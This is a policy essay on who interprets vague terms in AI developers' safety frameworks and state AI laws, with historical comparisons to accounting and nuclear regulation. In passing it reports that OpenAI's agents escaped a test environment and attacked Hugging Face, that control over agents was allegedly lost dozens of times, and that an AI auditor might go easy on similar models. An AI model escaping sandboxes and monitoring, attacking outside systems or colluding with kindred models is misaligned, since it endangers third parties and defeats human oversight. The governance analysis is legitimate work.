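*RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, quotes Anthropic as viewing the new wording as "a clarification of the intent" of the old one. Anthropic believed that its stated reasons for placing past models below the old threshold also applied to the new one. ConductAtlas points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that outsiders might disagree. In its list of updates, Anthropic wrote that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold to better match the danger it has in mind.

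Anthropic's explanation cannot show that the threshold stayed the same. If the company had raised it, its old reasons would still hold, because a model that falls short of a low threshold also falls short of a higher one. Anthropic would have to show that any model above the old threshold would also be above the new one. Its August finding, that its models may give attackers significant uplift but fall short of the new threshold, suggests otherwise. Under the old wording, that finding might well have put the models over the threshold.

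The change in the team could make the threshold easier to reach, since a model that helps only rich teams might now meet it when it didn't before. But the amount of help is likely to decide more cases, so Version 3.3 probably made the threshold harder to reach overall. The new wording is also clearer and easier to audit, because an auditor can ask which specialist a team would otherwise have had to recruit, whereas "significantly" offers no comparable test.

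When a company rewords a threshold, an auditor can apply the old and new wording to the same evidence and publish both verdicts, without having to settle what the company intended. If the verdicts match for every recent model, the company has a good case that it only clarified the text. If they differ, readers can see whether the threshold became stricter or looser. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of its changes, including for version 3.3 and the smaller clarification in version 3.1.

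Anthropic has sometimes interpreted unclear commitments against its own interest. In 2024 it counted replacing its placeholder autonomy tests as a lapse, although it considered the old policy ambiguous on the point. It said it would try to clarify ambiguities before they caused problems. OpenAI resolved the doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex in its own favour.

A developer can also choose which document counts under the law. Since May, OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 has been the Frontier Governance Framework. The company describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could therefore argue that breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework no longer violates SB 53, although it might still mislead the public.

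*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing the risk tiers described in the new document for cyber attack, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation. The document gives OpenAI some discretion, since it provides for tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of those for loss of control as exploratory. An auditor could easily confirm that the tiers were missing from the system cards, but not whether publishing them had been "practicable".

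Outsiders can interpret a definition as quickly as a company can. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought an internal OpenAI model already met the definition of "Critical" in cybersecurity. About two weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra might meet it. But outsiders work from public information, and a company doesn't have to answer them.

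### Industry bodies and government offices

The Frontier Model Forum could agree on shared definitions more easily than any single company, since its members wrote most of the thresholds. In February, OpenAI said it was working through the Forum on a shared understanding of cyber threats. An agreed definition would stop each company from choosing the reading that suits it. But the members would be interpreting promises that bind them, and competitors can agree on the loosest reading that all of them accept. The Forum can't penalise a member that ignores an agreed definition. It would do better to draft definitions that an independent body could then tighten and adopt.

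The state laws leave much of the interpreting to developers. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate and what would cause it to update the framework. The state does not define "adequate". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

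California is building institutions that could do more to standardize definitions. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes SB 813, which creates a voluntary class of auditors with government credentials. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the company's liability. The criteria for choosing these auditors are due by 1 May 2027. If the state required the auditors to use common definitions, courts would gradually see the same definitions across cases. Another law, AB 1405, creates a mandatory register of AI auditors from 2029. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on the audit laws and recommend whether to make independent verification compulsory.

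New York's law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. That office could probably run a system for answering companies' questions. In Illinois, auditors are likely to interpret the words first, because they must give a verdict every year. Unless the state publishes its own interpretations, two audit firms could apply different ones.

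Three states could also interpret nearly identical laws differently. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats state laws as tests Congress can learn from. Congress could compare the different interpretations, but a company operating in all three states would probably follow the strictest one or challenge it in court.

CAISI has the best technical knowledge of any American government body in this area, and its own cybersecurity specialists tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release. But it has no authority to decide what a state law or a company's framework means. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined that proposal clause by clause and found that CAISI would test models but could not block a release. Khan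 also argues that undefined terms will determine whether anyone can enforce such a plan. Even if Congress gave CAISI the power to interpret those terms, a company could challenge its interpretations in court. Since 2024, federal judges have generally had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency, unless Congress has clearly left the matter to that agency.

The European Commission has gone furthest in interpreting its rules. In July 2025, about two weeks before the duties on general-purpose models took effect, it published guidelines in which it answers hard questions, such as who is responsible for an adapted model. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final reading of the AI Act, but a company that ignores the guidelines risks enforcement action, because the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Code of Practice is less precise, since the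 meaning of terms like "appropriate" still depends on the company's own framework. California would not have to accept the Commission's interpretation of a term in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, even though the company uses the same document in both jurisdictions.

### Attorneys general and courts

Attorneys general can force a company to answer, usually after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In August, state attorneys general warned the company of "decisive action" in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). California sued on 16 November, asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the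 suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major lab has found. It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

The suit concerns the risk of a model getting past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring, which the disputed clause was meant to control. But even the Midas Project's reading might not have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing them and the clause applies to "large-scale internal deployment". A company could call a test with hundreds of agents a deployment or not, because the clause has no rule for telling the two apart.

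The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The first page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. That choice could change how a court reads vague words. In cases about misleading statements, California courts generally ask how a reasonable member of the public would understand the statement, so a company gains little from explaining afterwards that it intended a narrower promise.

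A court would still have to judge how much protection was enough. In the announcement *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the attorney general accuses OpenAI of lacking the safeguards needed "to adequately protect the public". That wording is as open to interpretation as anything in a safety framework, and the judge would have no outside standard to apply. Expert witnesses would probably argue over what other developers do.

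Courts also depend on the facts they can obtain. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, yet answered subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. An auditor with regular access to the company's logs could supply such facts years earlier.

Any ruling will come slowly and may have limited reach. A California trial court's decision binds only the parties, and only published appellate decisions bind other courts. The parties could also settle, and their agreement might define terms such as "sandbox" or "adequate monitoring" for OpenAI alone. Other developers and their auditors could still borrow those definitions.

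### How detailed a framework should be

Precise frameworks leave less to interpret. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They write that lawmakers can lock in bad rules by acting too soon or leave people exposed by waiting. In their view, SB 53 eases this dilemma by letting companies design their own practices, on condition that they disclose the evidence and that government can check it.

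Under that bargain, the state can trust a company to choose its own test for long-range autonomy, but it can verify the choice only if the framework specifies the test, the result that would trigger safeguards, and the person who decides. The framework doesn't need to include the exact questions, which would go out of date and might help someone cheat. OpenAI's clause on misalignment fell short of this standard because it pointed to an appendix of possible safeguards but left out the condition that, on OpenAI's account, decided whether any of them were required.

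More detail also increases a company's legal risk under SB 53, because the state can enforce each added sentence as a promise. A company that fears penalties may write less. Officials could reduce that fear by being more lenient when a company promptly and publicly corrects an unclear sentence than when it offers its interpretation only after a complaint.

### What would make an answer binding

A law can give a body the power to interpret a developer's commitments, and so can a contract between a company and its auditor, but published expert advice binds no one by itself. Because SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, a developer could also name an outside body in its framework to settle disputes over the wording. Ignoring that body's answer would then breach the framework, which the state could enforce. Companies may resist giving up this control, but a regulator or a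 large customer could ask for it.

The body would also need a procedure for questions. A developer, its auditor, or a group like the Midas Project should be able to ask one before a release. The questioner would describe the facts and quote the words at issue, and the body would have to reply by a deadline. Otherwise, a company about to release a model would go ahead on its own reading. Accounting and nuclear regulation both have established procedures for such questions.

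The body has to publish its answers with reasons, though it can first remove names and security details. Otherwise, each company will get private advice that its competitors cannot check or use. Auditors need the reasons because the next case will differ a little, and they have to know which facts decided the last one.

Each answer needs a date and the version of the text it interprets. Anthropic published versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 within eight weeks in 2026, so an undated answer about "the Responsible Scaling Policy" could easily be applied to the wrong version.

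The hardest question is how to apply an interpretation to past conduct. If the interpretation explains what the words always meant, a company that followed another reading was in breach from the start, but if it creates a new rule, punishing earlier conduct would be unfair. A workable compromise is to protect companies that asked for an interpretation or published their own before acting, and to hold all others to the interpretation eventually given. OpenAI published its reading at the same time as GPT-5.3-Codex, so nobody could object to it before the release.

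An answer to the dispute over the GPT-5.3-Codex clause might look like this. The date and time limit are placeholders.

- Question: does a model rated "High" in cybersecurity need safeguards against misalignment before wide internal use if its developer has seen no evidence of long-range autonomy?
- Answer: yes, unless the developer has run tests that could have detected such autonomy and has shown an outside reviewer the results. A developer that rates a model "High" because it cannot rule out the ability must apply the same caution to autonomy.
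- Text and date: this interprets version 2 of the Preparedness Framework and applies to models that enter wide internal use from 1 April 2026.
- Past conduct: a developer that relied on another reading has 60 days to add the safeguards or write the missing report. It faces no penalty if it published that reading before the model entered wide internal use.
- Remaining judgement: which tests could have detected long-range autonomy, and how many employees make internal use "large-scale".

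OpenAI could have met this standard by writing a report that its own framework already describes. If OpenAI had published its interpretation of the wording in time, The Midas Project would have lost its claim for a penalty, but it would have had a public, reasoned interpretation to cite when challenging the next release.

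## How long codification took in accounting and nuclear power

An answer like the one drafted for OpenAI's misalignment clause settles only one dispute. Auditors need many such answers, along with criteria for most of what they have to judge. Two older fields give some idea of how long it takes to develop them. Accountants have examined American companies' published accounts under federal law since the 1930s, and the US government has judged the safety of privately owned reactors since the 1950s. In both fields, people had to apply words such as "probable" and "adequate" long before anyone had defined them precisely.

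The answer depends on where the clock stops, so it helps to measure to three points:

- First official criteria: a recognised body publishes some criteria, however incomplete.
- Workable criteria: the criteria cover most of what a professional has to judge, and a standing body keeps them up to date.
- One complete code: a single text replaces the scattered rules and interpretations.

Dating workable criteria takes some judgement, because nobody announces the day on which they arrive.

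### Accounting: 76 years to a single code

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. These laws required companies that sold shares to the public to publish accounts examined by an independent accountant. The 1934 Act also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had the power to write accounting rules but mostly left them to the profession. In 1938, the SEC announced that it would presume accounts misleading if they relied on principles without "substantial authoritative support".

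Auditors therefore worked for several years with no official criteria. In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants set up a committee on accounting procedure, which issued 51 research bulletins, according to the history in *U.S. GAAP Codification of Accounting Standards*. The committee mostly dealt with problems one at a time, as they arose. The Accounting Principles Board replaced it in 1959, and in 1973 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) took over with full-time members.

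Workable accounting criteria can reasonably be dated to 1973, 40 years after the first law. By then a permanent body wrote the standards, and IAS Plus' *Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB)* records that both the SEC and the accountants' institute recognise them as authoritative. The institute amended its rules of conduct in May 1973 to recognise them.

By the 2000s accountants had the opposite problem, which FASB called "standards overload". The answer to a question might be in a standard, an interpretation, a technical bulletin or a set of staff questions and answers. FASB spent five years merging thousands of standards issued over half a century, according to FW Cook's *FASB Launches New Accounting Standards Codification* (2009), a pay consultancy's letter to clients. On 1 July 2009 the Codification replaced all the earlier documents and became the single authoritative source apart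 from the SEC's own guidance, according to IAS Plus' *FASB Codification will take effect 1 July* (2009).

The merger created no new standards. Gathering the rules into one text took five years, while producing rules worth gathering took about seventy.

### Nuclear power: 21 years to a review plan

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to ensure that each plant would provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Congress did not define the phrase.

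According to the US government's official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged every application separately because the technology was too new for universal standards and the agency wanted companies to try different designs. Engineers did not yet know how years of radiation would affect a reactor's materials. In 1956 the chairman of the AEC's panel of outside advisers told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Reviewers of AI safety cases are in much the same position today.

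That judgement was challenged almost immediately. In 1956 the AEC let a group of utilities start building an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie despite its advisers' reservations. The agency was also responsible for promoting nuclear power, and Walker and Wellock write that its competing duties gradually damaged its credibility on safety. Trade unions challenged the permit in court. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the AEC could allow construction on "reasonable assurance" of safety and postpone a definitive finding of adequate protection until the company applied to run the plant. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though the accident did not harm the public.

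The AEC set numerical limits early on one subject, radiation doses. The limits took effect in 1957 and allowed members of the public a tenth of the dose allowed for workers. The agency could move quickly because independent scientific bodies had already recommended limits, and it tightened its own in 1961 after those bodies revised theirs.

Rules for reactor design took far longer, partly because the reactors kept changing. In the late 1960s utilities were ordering plants of up to about 1,000 megawatts, although operating experience extended only to about 200. Between 1963 and 1969 the AEC issued 38 construction permits for units bigger than the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant. In 1967 an expert report concluded that a melted core could breach the containment building, which engineers had treated as the last independent barrier. Earlier approvals had relied on that assumption, and the growth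 in reactor size had undermined it. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's caseload rose by about 600% while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%, and the average construction permit review lengthened from about one year to more than 18 months.

The AEC adopted its general design criteria in 1971, after it had approved dozens of large plants. Some of the criteria pair a vague word with a number. Criterion 19, for example, requires "adequate" radiation protection in the control room, such that nobody there receives more than 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) during an accident, according to *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1975 the NRC took over the AEC's safety work and published the Standard Review Plan, which sets out what its reviewers should check and which results they should accept for particular accidents. Two reviewers could now reach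 the same verdict on the same application for the same reasons, so 1975 is a fair date for workable criteria.

The NRC did not publish safety goals with numerical limits on acceptable risk until 1986. One goal is that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. If the ordinary risk is 5 in 10,000 a year, an accident should add no more than 5 in 10 million. The NRC kept these goals separate from the legal standard of adequate protection, which it still judges mainly by compliance with its rules. It did not adopt a comprehensive risk-based system for overseeing plants until 2000, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026).

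An appeals court has since ruled that the agency may not weigh economic costs when it decides what adequate protection requires, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*. But in 2009 another appeals court, quoted by the case-law site Syfert, noted that the statute still does not define the phrase. A similar partial ruling would help with AI. A court or regulator that could not define "adequate" safeguards might still decide whether a developer may take its competitors' weaker safeguards into account.

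| Point reached | Accounting, from the 1933 Act | Nuclear power, from the 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| First official criteria | 1939, after 6 years | 1957 for radiation doses, after 3 years; 1971 for reactor design, after 17 |
| Workable criteria | 1973, after 40 years | 1975, after 21 years |
| One complete code | 2009, after 76 years | None after 72 years |

The last entry is also a judgement, because the NRC's binding rules are in one part of federal law, but the methods for meeting them are spread across the review plan, regulatory guides and industry guidelines.

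### How "minimal" got its numbers

Nuclear plants constantly replace parts and rewrite procedures, so the NRC had to decide when a changed system needs a new review, a question AI developers now face with every update. The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 50.59, dates from 1962 and lets a plant make changes without approval unless they meet certain conditions. After a revision in 1968, a plant needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased".

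Industry and government read those words differently for years. The NRC's staff took them literally in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (1997), requiring approval for any rise in the calculated radiation dose, and even for uncertainty about whether an accident had become more likely. Many plants followed a less strict industry guide from 1989. The NRC never endorsed it, although its staff thought the guide produced sound evaluations in most cases.

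The disagreement became urgent in 1995, when the NRC recognised that Millstone Unit 1, a plant in Connecticut, had been refuelling in a way its safety analysis did not cover. NRC staff reviewed the whole process and traced the everyday difficulties to unclear wording. They warned that plants following the industry guide on radiation doses could face enforcement.

In March 1998 the commissioners ordered a new rule. The final version, issued in October 1999, requires approval for "more than a minimal increase" in how often an accident happens, how likely safety equipment is to fail, or how much radiation people would receive. The NRC had replaced one vague phrase with another, and some commenters on the draft complained and asked for numbers. The agency supplied them only for radiation doses. According to NRC (1999), agency staff met the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body,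 in March 1999 to discuss better guidance on frequency and likelihood, and the institute concluded that it could not be more definite.

Eleven months later it was. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000) put a number on each kind of increase.

| What the change affects | An increase is minimal if |
|---|---|
| How often an accident happens | The calculated frequency rises by no more than 10%, or stays below one in a million a year |
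| How likely equipment is to fail | The calculated likelihood no more than doubles |
| The radiation dose from an accident | The dose uses up no more than 10% of the remaining margin below the legal limit, and stays within the guideline for that accident |

For radiation, let D be the dose calculated before the change, D′ the dose after it, L the legal limit and G the guideline in the Standard Review Plan. The increase is minimal if both of these hold:

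D′ − D ≤ 0.1 × (L − D)

D′ ≤ G

The institute and the NRC worked through the same examples, all in rem:

| Accident | Dose before and after | Legal limit | Largest allowed rise | Guideline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped fuel | 50, 70 | 300 | 25 | 75 | No approval needed |
| Dropped fuel | 25, 65 | 300 | 27.5 | 75 | Approval needed |
| Loss of coolant, control room staff | 4, 4.5 | 5 | 0.1 | None given | Approval needed |

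The plant in the second row ends up with a lower dose than the one in the first, yet it needs approval because its dose rose by 40 rem. This is because the test determines only when the NRC should take a look, not whether the plant is safe. Much of the trouble with words like "substantially modified" in AI law comes from using one phrase for both purposes. A reassessment trigger can be crude, because a false alarm only leads to an extra review.

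Because the test compares each change with the plant's latest figures, small increases can add up. Eight successive rises of 10% would each pass, but together they would more than double the frequency of an accident. For radiation, the guideline acts as a ceiling, which is why the second condition matters. A criterion for AI models could likewise compare each update with both the previous version and a fixed limit.

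The numbers apply only if a plant chooses to calculate. Most evaluations rely on engineering judgement, which the guide supports with firm rules and examples. A change that reduces the number of backup systems always needs approval, while adding a valve or a protective device usually doesn't, provided the plant still meets its design standards. An AI developer could write a similar list, in which giving a model a new kind of tool always triggers a reassessment and changing the layout of its chat window never does.

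The NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), published that November, accepted a revised version of the institute's guide as one way to comply. Plants may use other methods, which the NRC judges case by case. Industry had drafted the numbers, and a regulator with legal power had negotiated and endorsed them. One commenter had objected that if definitions were written into the rule, every change in interpretation would need a new rulemaking. The NRC kept its definitions in the rule anyway, but it left most of the numbers in the guide, which is easier to revise.

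The 10% test for radiation has lasted. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 96-07, Appendix C* (2011), draft guidance for new reactors, repeats it. In 1999 the NRC rejected a suggestion to judge what counts as "minimal" by a plant's calculated risk of a melted core, because those calculations covered severe accidents that the rule did not. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, unveiled on 1 July 2026, proposes allowing that method as an option. It would also let companies depart from the general design criteria without a formal exemption. The NRC is therefore still revising its basic rules 72 years after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

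The numbers came 38 years after the 1962 rule, five years after Millstone, and 32 months after the commissioners' order. For planning, the last figure is the most useful because it measures how long the work took once someone with authority had decided to do it.

### Fifty years of "probable" without a number

In 1975 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting standards, issued Statement No. 5 on how companies should report possible losses, such as the cost of losing a lawsuit. If a loss is "probable" and the company can estimate it, the company must deduct it from income straight away. FASB defined "probable" as "likely to occur" and gave no percentage. If the loss is less than probable but "reasonably possible", the company must describe it in the notes to the accounts. It can usually leave out a loss if the chance of it is "remote".

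Suppose a company has a 60% chance of losing a $50 million case. An auditor who takes "probable" to mean above 50% will insist that the company deduct $50 million from its profit, while one who takes it to mean above 75% will accept a paragraph in the notes. Both have followed the standard. International accounting standards define the same word as "more likely than not", so the first auditor's reading is required in many other countries.

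Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1994), in *Between-Auditor Differences in the Interpretation of Probability Phrases*, asked audit managers to assign probabilities to 23 phrases that auditors use, and found that several of the phrases meant much the same to them. A year later, the same researchers reported in *Context‐Dependence of Auditors' Interpretations of the SFAS No. 5 Probability Expressions* that audit managers attached a higher number to "probable" when the kind of event in question was more common, although FASB had intended the word to mean the same everywhere.

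Language adds to the differences. *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* compared American accountants with two groups of German-speaking accountants, one reading the terms in English and the other in German, and found significant differences among the three groups. But *Auditors interpretations of `in-isolation' verbal probability expressions*, a study of 55 auditors in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore, reports national differences for one of the 20 expressions it tested, "virtually certain".

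Du, Stevens and McEnroe (2011) found in an experiment that people agreed more closely when they saw numbers next to the words, but FASB has kept "probable" without a number. One likely reason is that nobody can calculate the chance of losing a particular lawsuit, so companies could avoid a 70% threshold by claiming 69%.

Audits have worked for half a century despite the vagueness of "probable", for three reasons. An auditor can ask the company's lawyers for a written opinion on each case. The middle category makes disagreements matter less, since readers learn about the lawsuit even when the auditor and the company put it below "probable". Lawsuits also end, so if a company keeps losing cases that it had called improbable, its auditor will find out within a few years.

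AI auditors could borrow the middle category now. A developer whose tests neither rule a threshold in nor rule it out could be required to publish that result and the evidence, even where its framework requires no further safeguards. The third protection is harder to copy, because nobody can wait for biological attacks to learn whether the threshold for "significant uplift" was set at the right level.

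### What scandals and accidents did

Both professions started work before they had a full code. Accountants signed audit opinions for 76 years before the Codification, and the AEC licensed reactors for well over a decade before it had general design criteria. This is good evidence that audits can begin early, but weaker evidence that early audits protect the public, since several important advances came only after something had gone wrong.

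In late 1938 investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported millions of dollars' worth of inventory that did not exist. Its auditors had checked the paperwork but not the warehouses. Within months the accountants' institute told auditors to watch companies count their inventory and to confirm debts with the customers who supposedly owed them. The collapse of Enron in 2001 led Congress to create the board that now oversees the auditors of public companies.

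Nuclear regulation has a similar history. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned for more than seven hours. New fire protection rules followed, according to an NRC timeline. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the agency reviewed its whole approach, and its work on numerical safety goals sped up. The argument over 50.59 became public because of Millstone, even though nobody was hurt there.

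AI has already had a small example of a scandal prompting action. Companies signed the White House accord about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But a scandal mostly speeds up rules against the same kind of failure. Stocktaking rules would not have caught Enron, and fire rules did not prevent Three Mile Island. AI may well follow this older pattern, but supporters of exact criteria reasonably argue that the worst AI accidents could be too large to learn from, which makes waiting for accidents a poor plan.

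### How far the comparison holds

Some differences suggest that codification will take longer in AI. Reactors run for decades, and their designs change slowly. They outgrew some of the AEC's assumptions in the 1960s, but that took most of a decade, whereas some tests have become too easy for AI models within months. Accounting and nuclear power also each had a single national body that could settle arguments once it chose to, and AI has none.

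Other differences favour faster codification in AI. Its rule-writers can borrow methods that accountants and nuclear engineers had to invent, including auditing standards, numerical risk goals and pairing a loose rule with a revisable guide. AI testers can also gather some kinds of evidence much faster. They can attack a model's safeguards thousands of times in a week, whereas engineers had to wait years to learn how often a valve fails.

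AI can speed up the work too. Models could compare hundreds of audit reports to find the words auditors disagree on, draft alternative definitions, and try each one on past cases. They can also run many of the tests on other models, though auditors would have to check that work, since a model might be too lenient with a system like itself. Some steps will still take almost as long. Novices in a laboratory trial need time to learn, and companies and the public need time to read a draft and object. Computing also cannot decide how much risk a society should accept. The NRC took 32 years to express that as a number, and the number still does not define adequate protection.

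Faster AI research also speeds up the development that the rules are meant to cover. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, a committee would have to work about twice as fast as before just to keep up.

### The EU Code of Practice, written in nine months

The EU's Code of Practice shows how quickly a first text can appear when a law sets a deadline. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and work on the Code began on 30 September, when the Commission brought together independent experts, companies, academics and campaigners. The experts published three drafts for comment, and the final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after work began. This was about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May, but before the duties on general-purpose models took effect that August.

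The EU had its first official criteria less than a year after its law, while nuclear radiation limits took three years and accounting criteria took six. The EU drafters had a head start because they could build on safety frameworks that companies had already published.

The Code does not yet give auditors workable criteria for the hardest questions, since each company that signs it still sets its own risk tiers. Nine months was enough time to agree on which steps a company must take, but not on what result each step should produce. The proposal to set federal hazard levels in six months would probably leave the same gap. The NRC, with decades of experience with its own rule, needed seven months just to get from the commissioners' order to a draft.

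### An estimate

The rewriting of 50.59 is the best basis for an estimate because it turned one vague phrase into usable guidance and left dated records of each step. It took 32 months, including about two for public comment on the rule and perhaps two more for comment on the guide. If AI tools halved the other 28 months and the comment periods stayed the same, the work would take 18 months. The estimate is therefore 18 to 32 months for a term on which good evidence already exists.

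Terms about uplift need new evidence before anyone can start writing guidance on them, because Active Site's laboratory trial was too small to detect a doubling. A larger pilot followed by a trial of several hundred people would probably take two to three years.

| What the criteria would cover | Likely date, if work starts now | What the date rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, records, sign-offs and published reports | Before 2028 | Auditors already check such things in other fields |
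| Strength of safeguards, and when to test again | Mid-2028 to late 2029 | The 18 to 32 months for 50.59 |
| Significant uplift | Mid-2030 to late 2032 | Two to three years of trials, then the same 18 to 32 months |
| One complete code | Mid-2030s at the earliest | FASB's five-year merger, or half that with AI, after the rest is done |

Illinois's first compulsory audits, which begin in January 2028, would therefore come before workable criteria for safeguards and years before workable criteria for uplift. The gap for safeguards could have been smaller if the state had told someone to write criteria when the law was signed. The audit duty starts eighteen months after the signing, which is the low end of the range for safeguards.

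These dates could easily be wrong. They rest on a single case, which was favourable because the NRC had a settled technology, a cooperative trade body and the power to enforce the outcome. The assumption that AI will halve the drafting time is a guess. The assumption that work starts now may be the most doubtful, because no American body has both the authority to write these criteria and an instruction to begin. The industry and the NRC disagreed about 50.59 for at least six years before the commissioners ordered a new rule. A similar delay would push workable criteria for safeguards into the mid-2030s, but a serious accident, or a law with a deadline like the EU's, could bring them forward by years.
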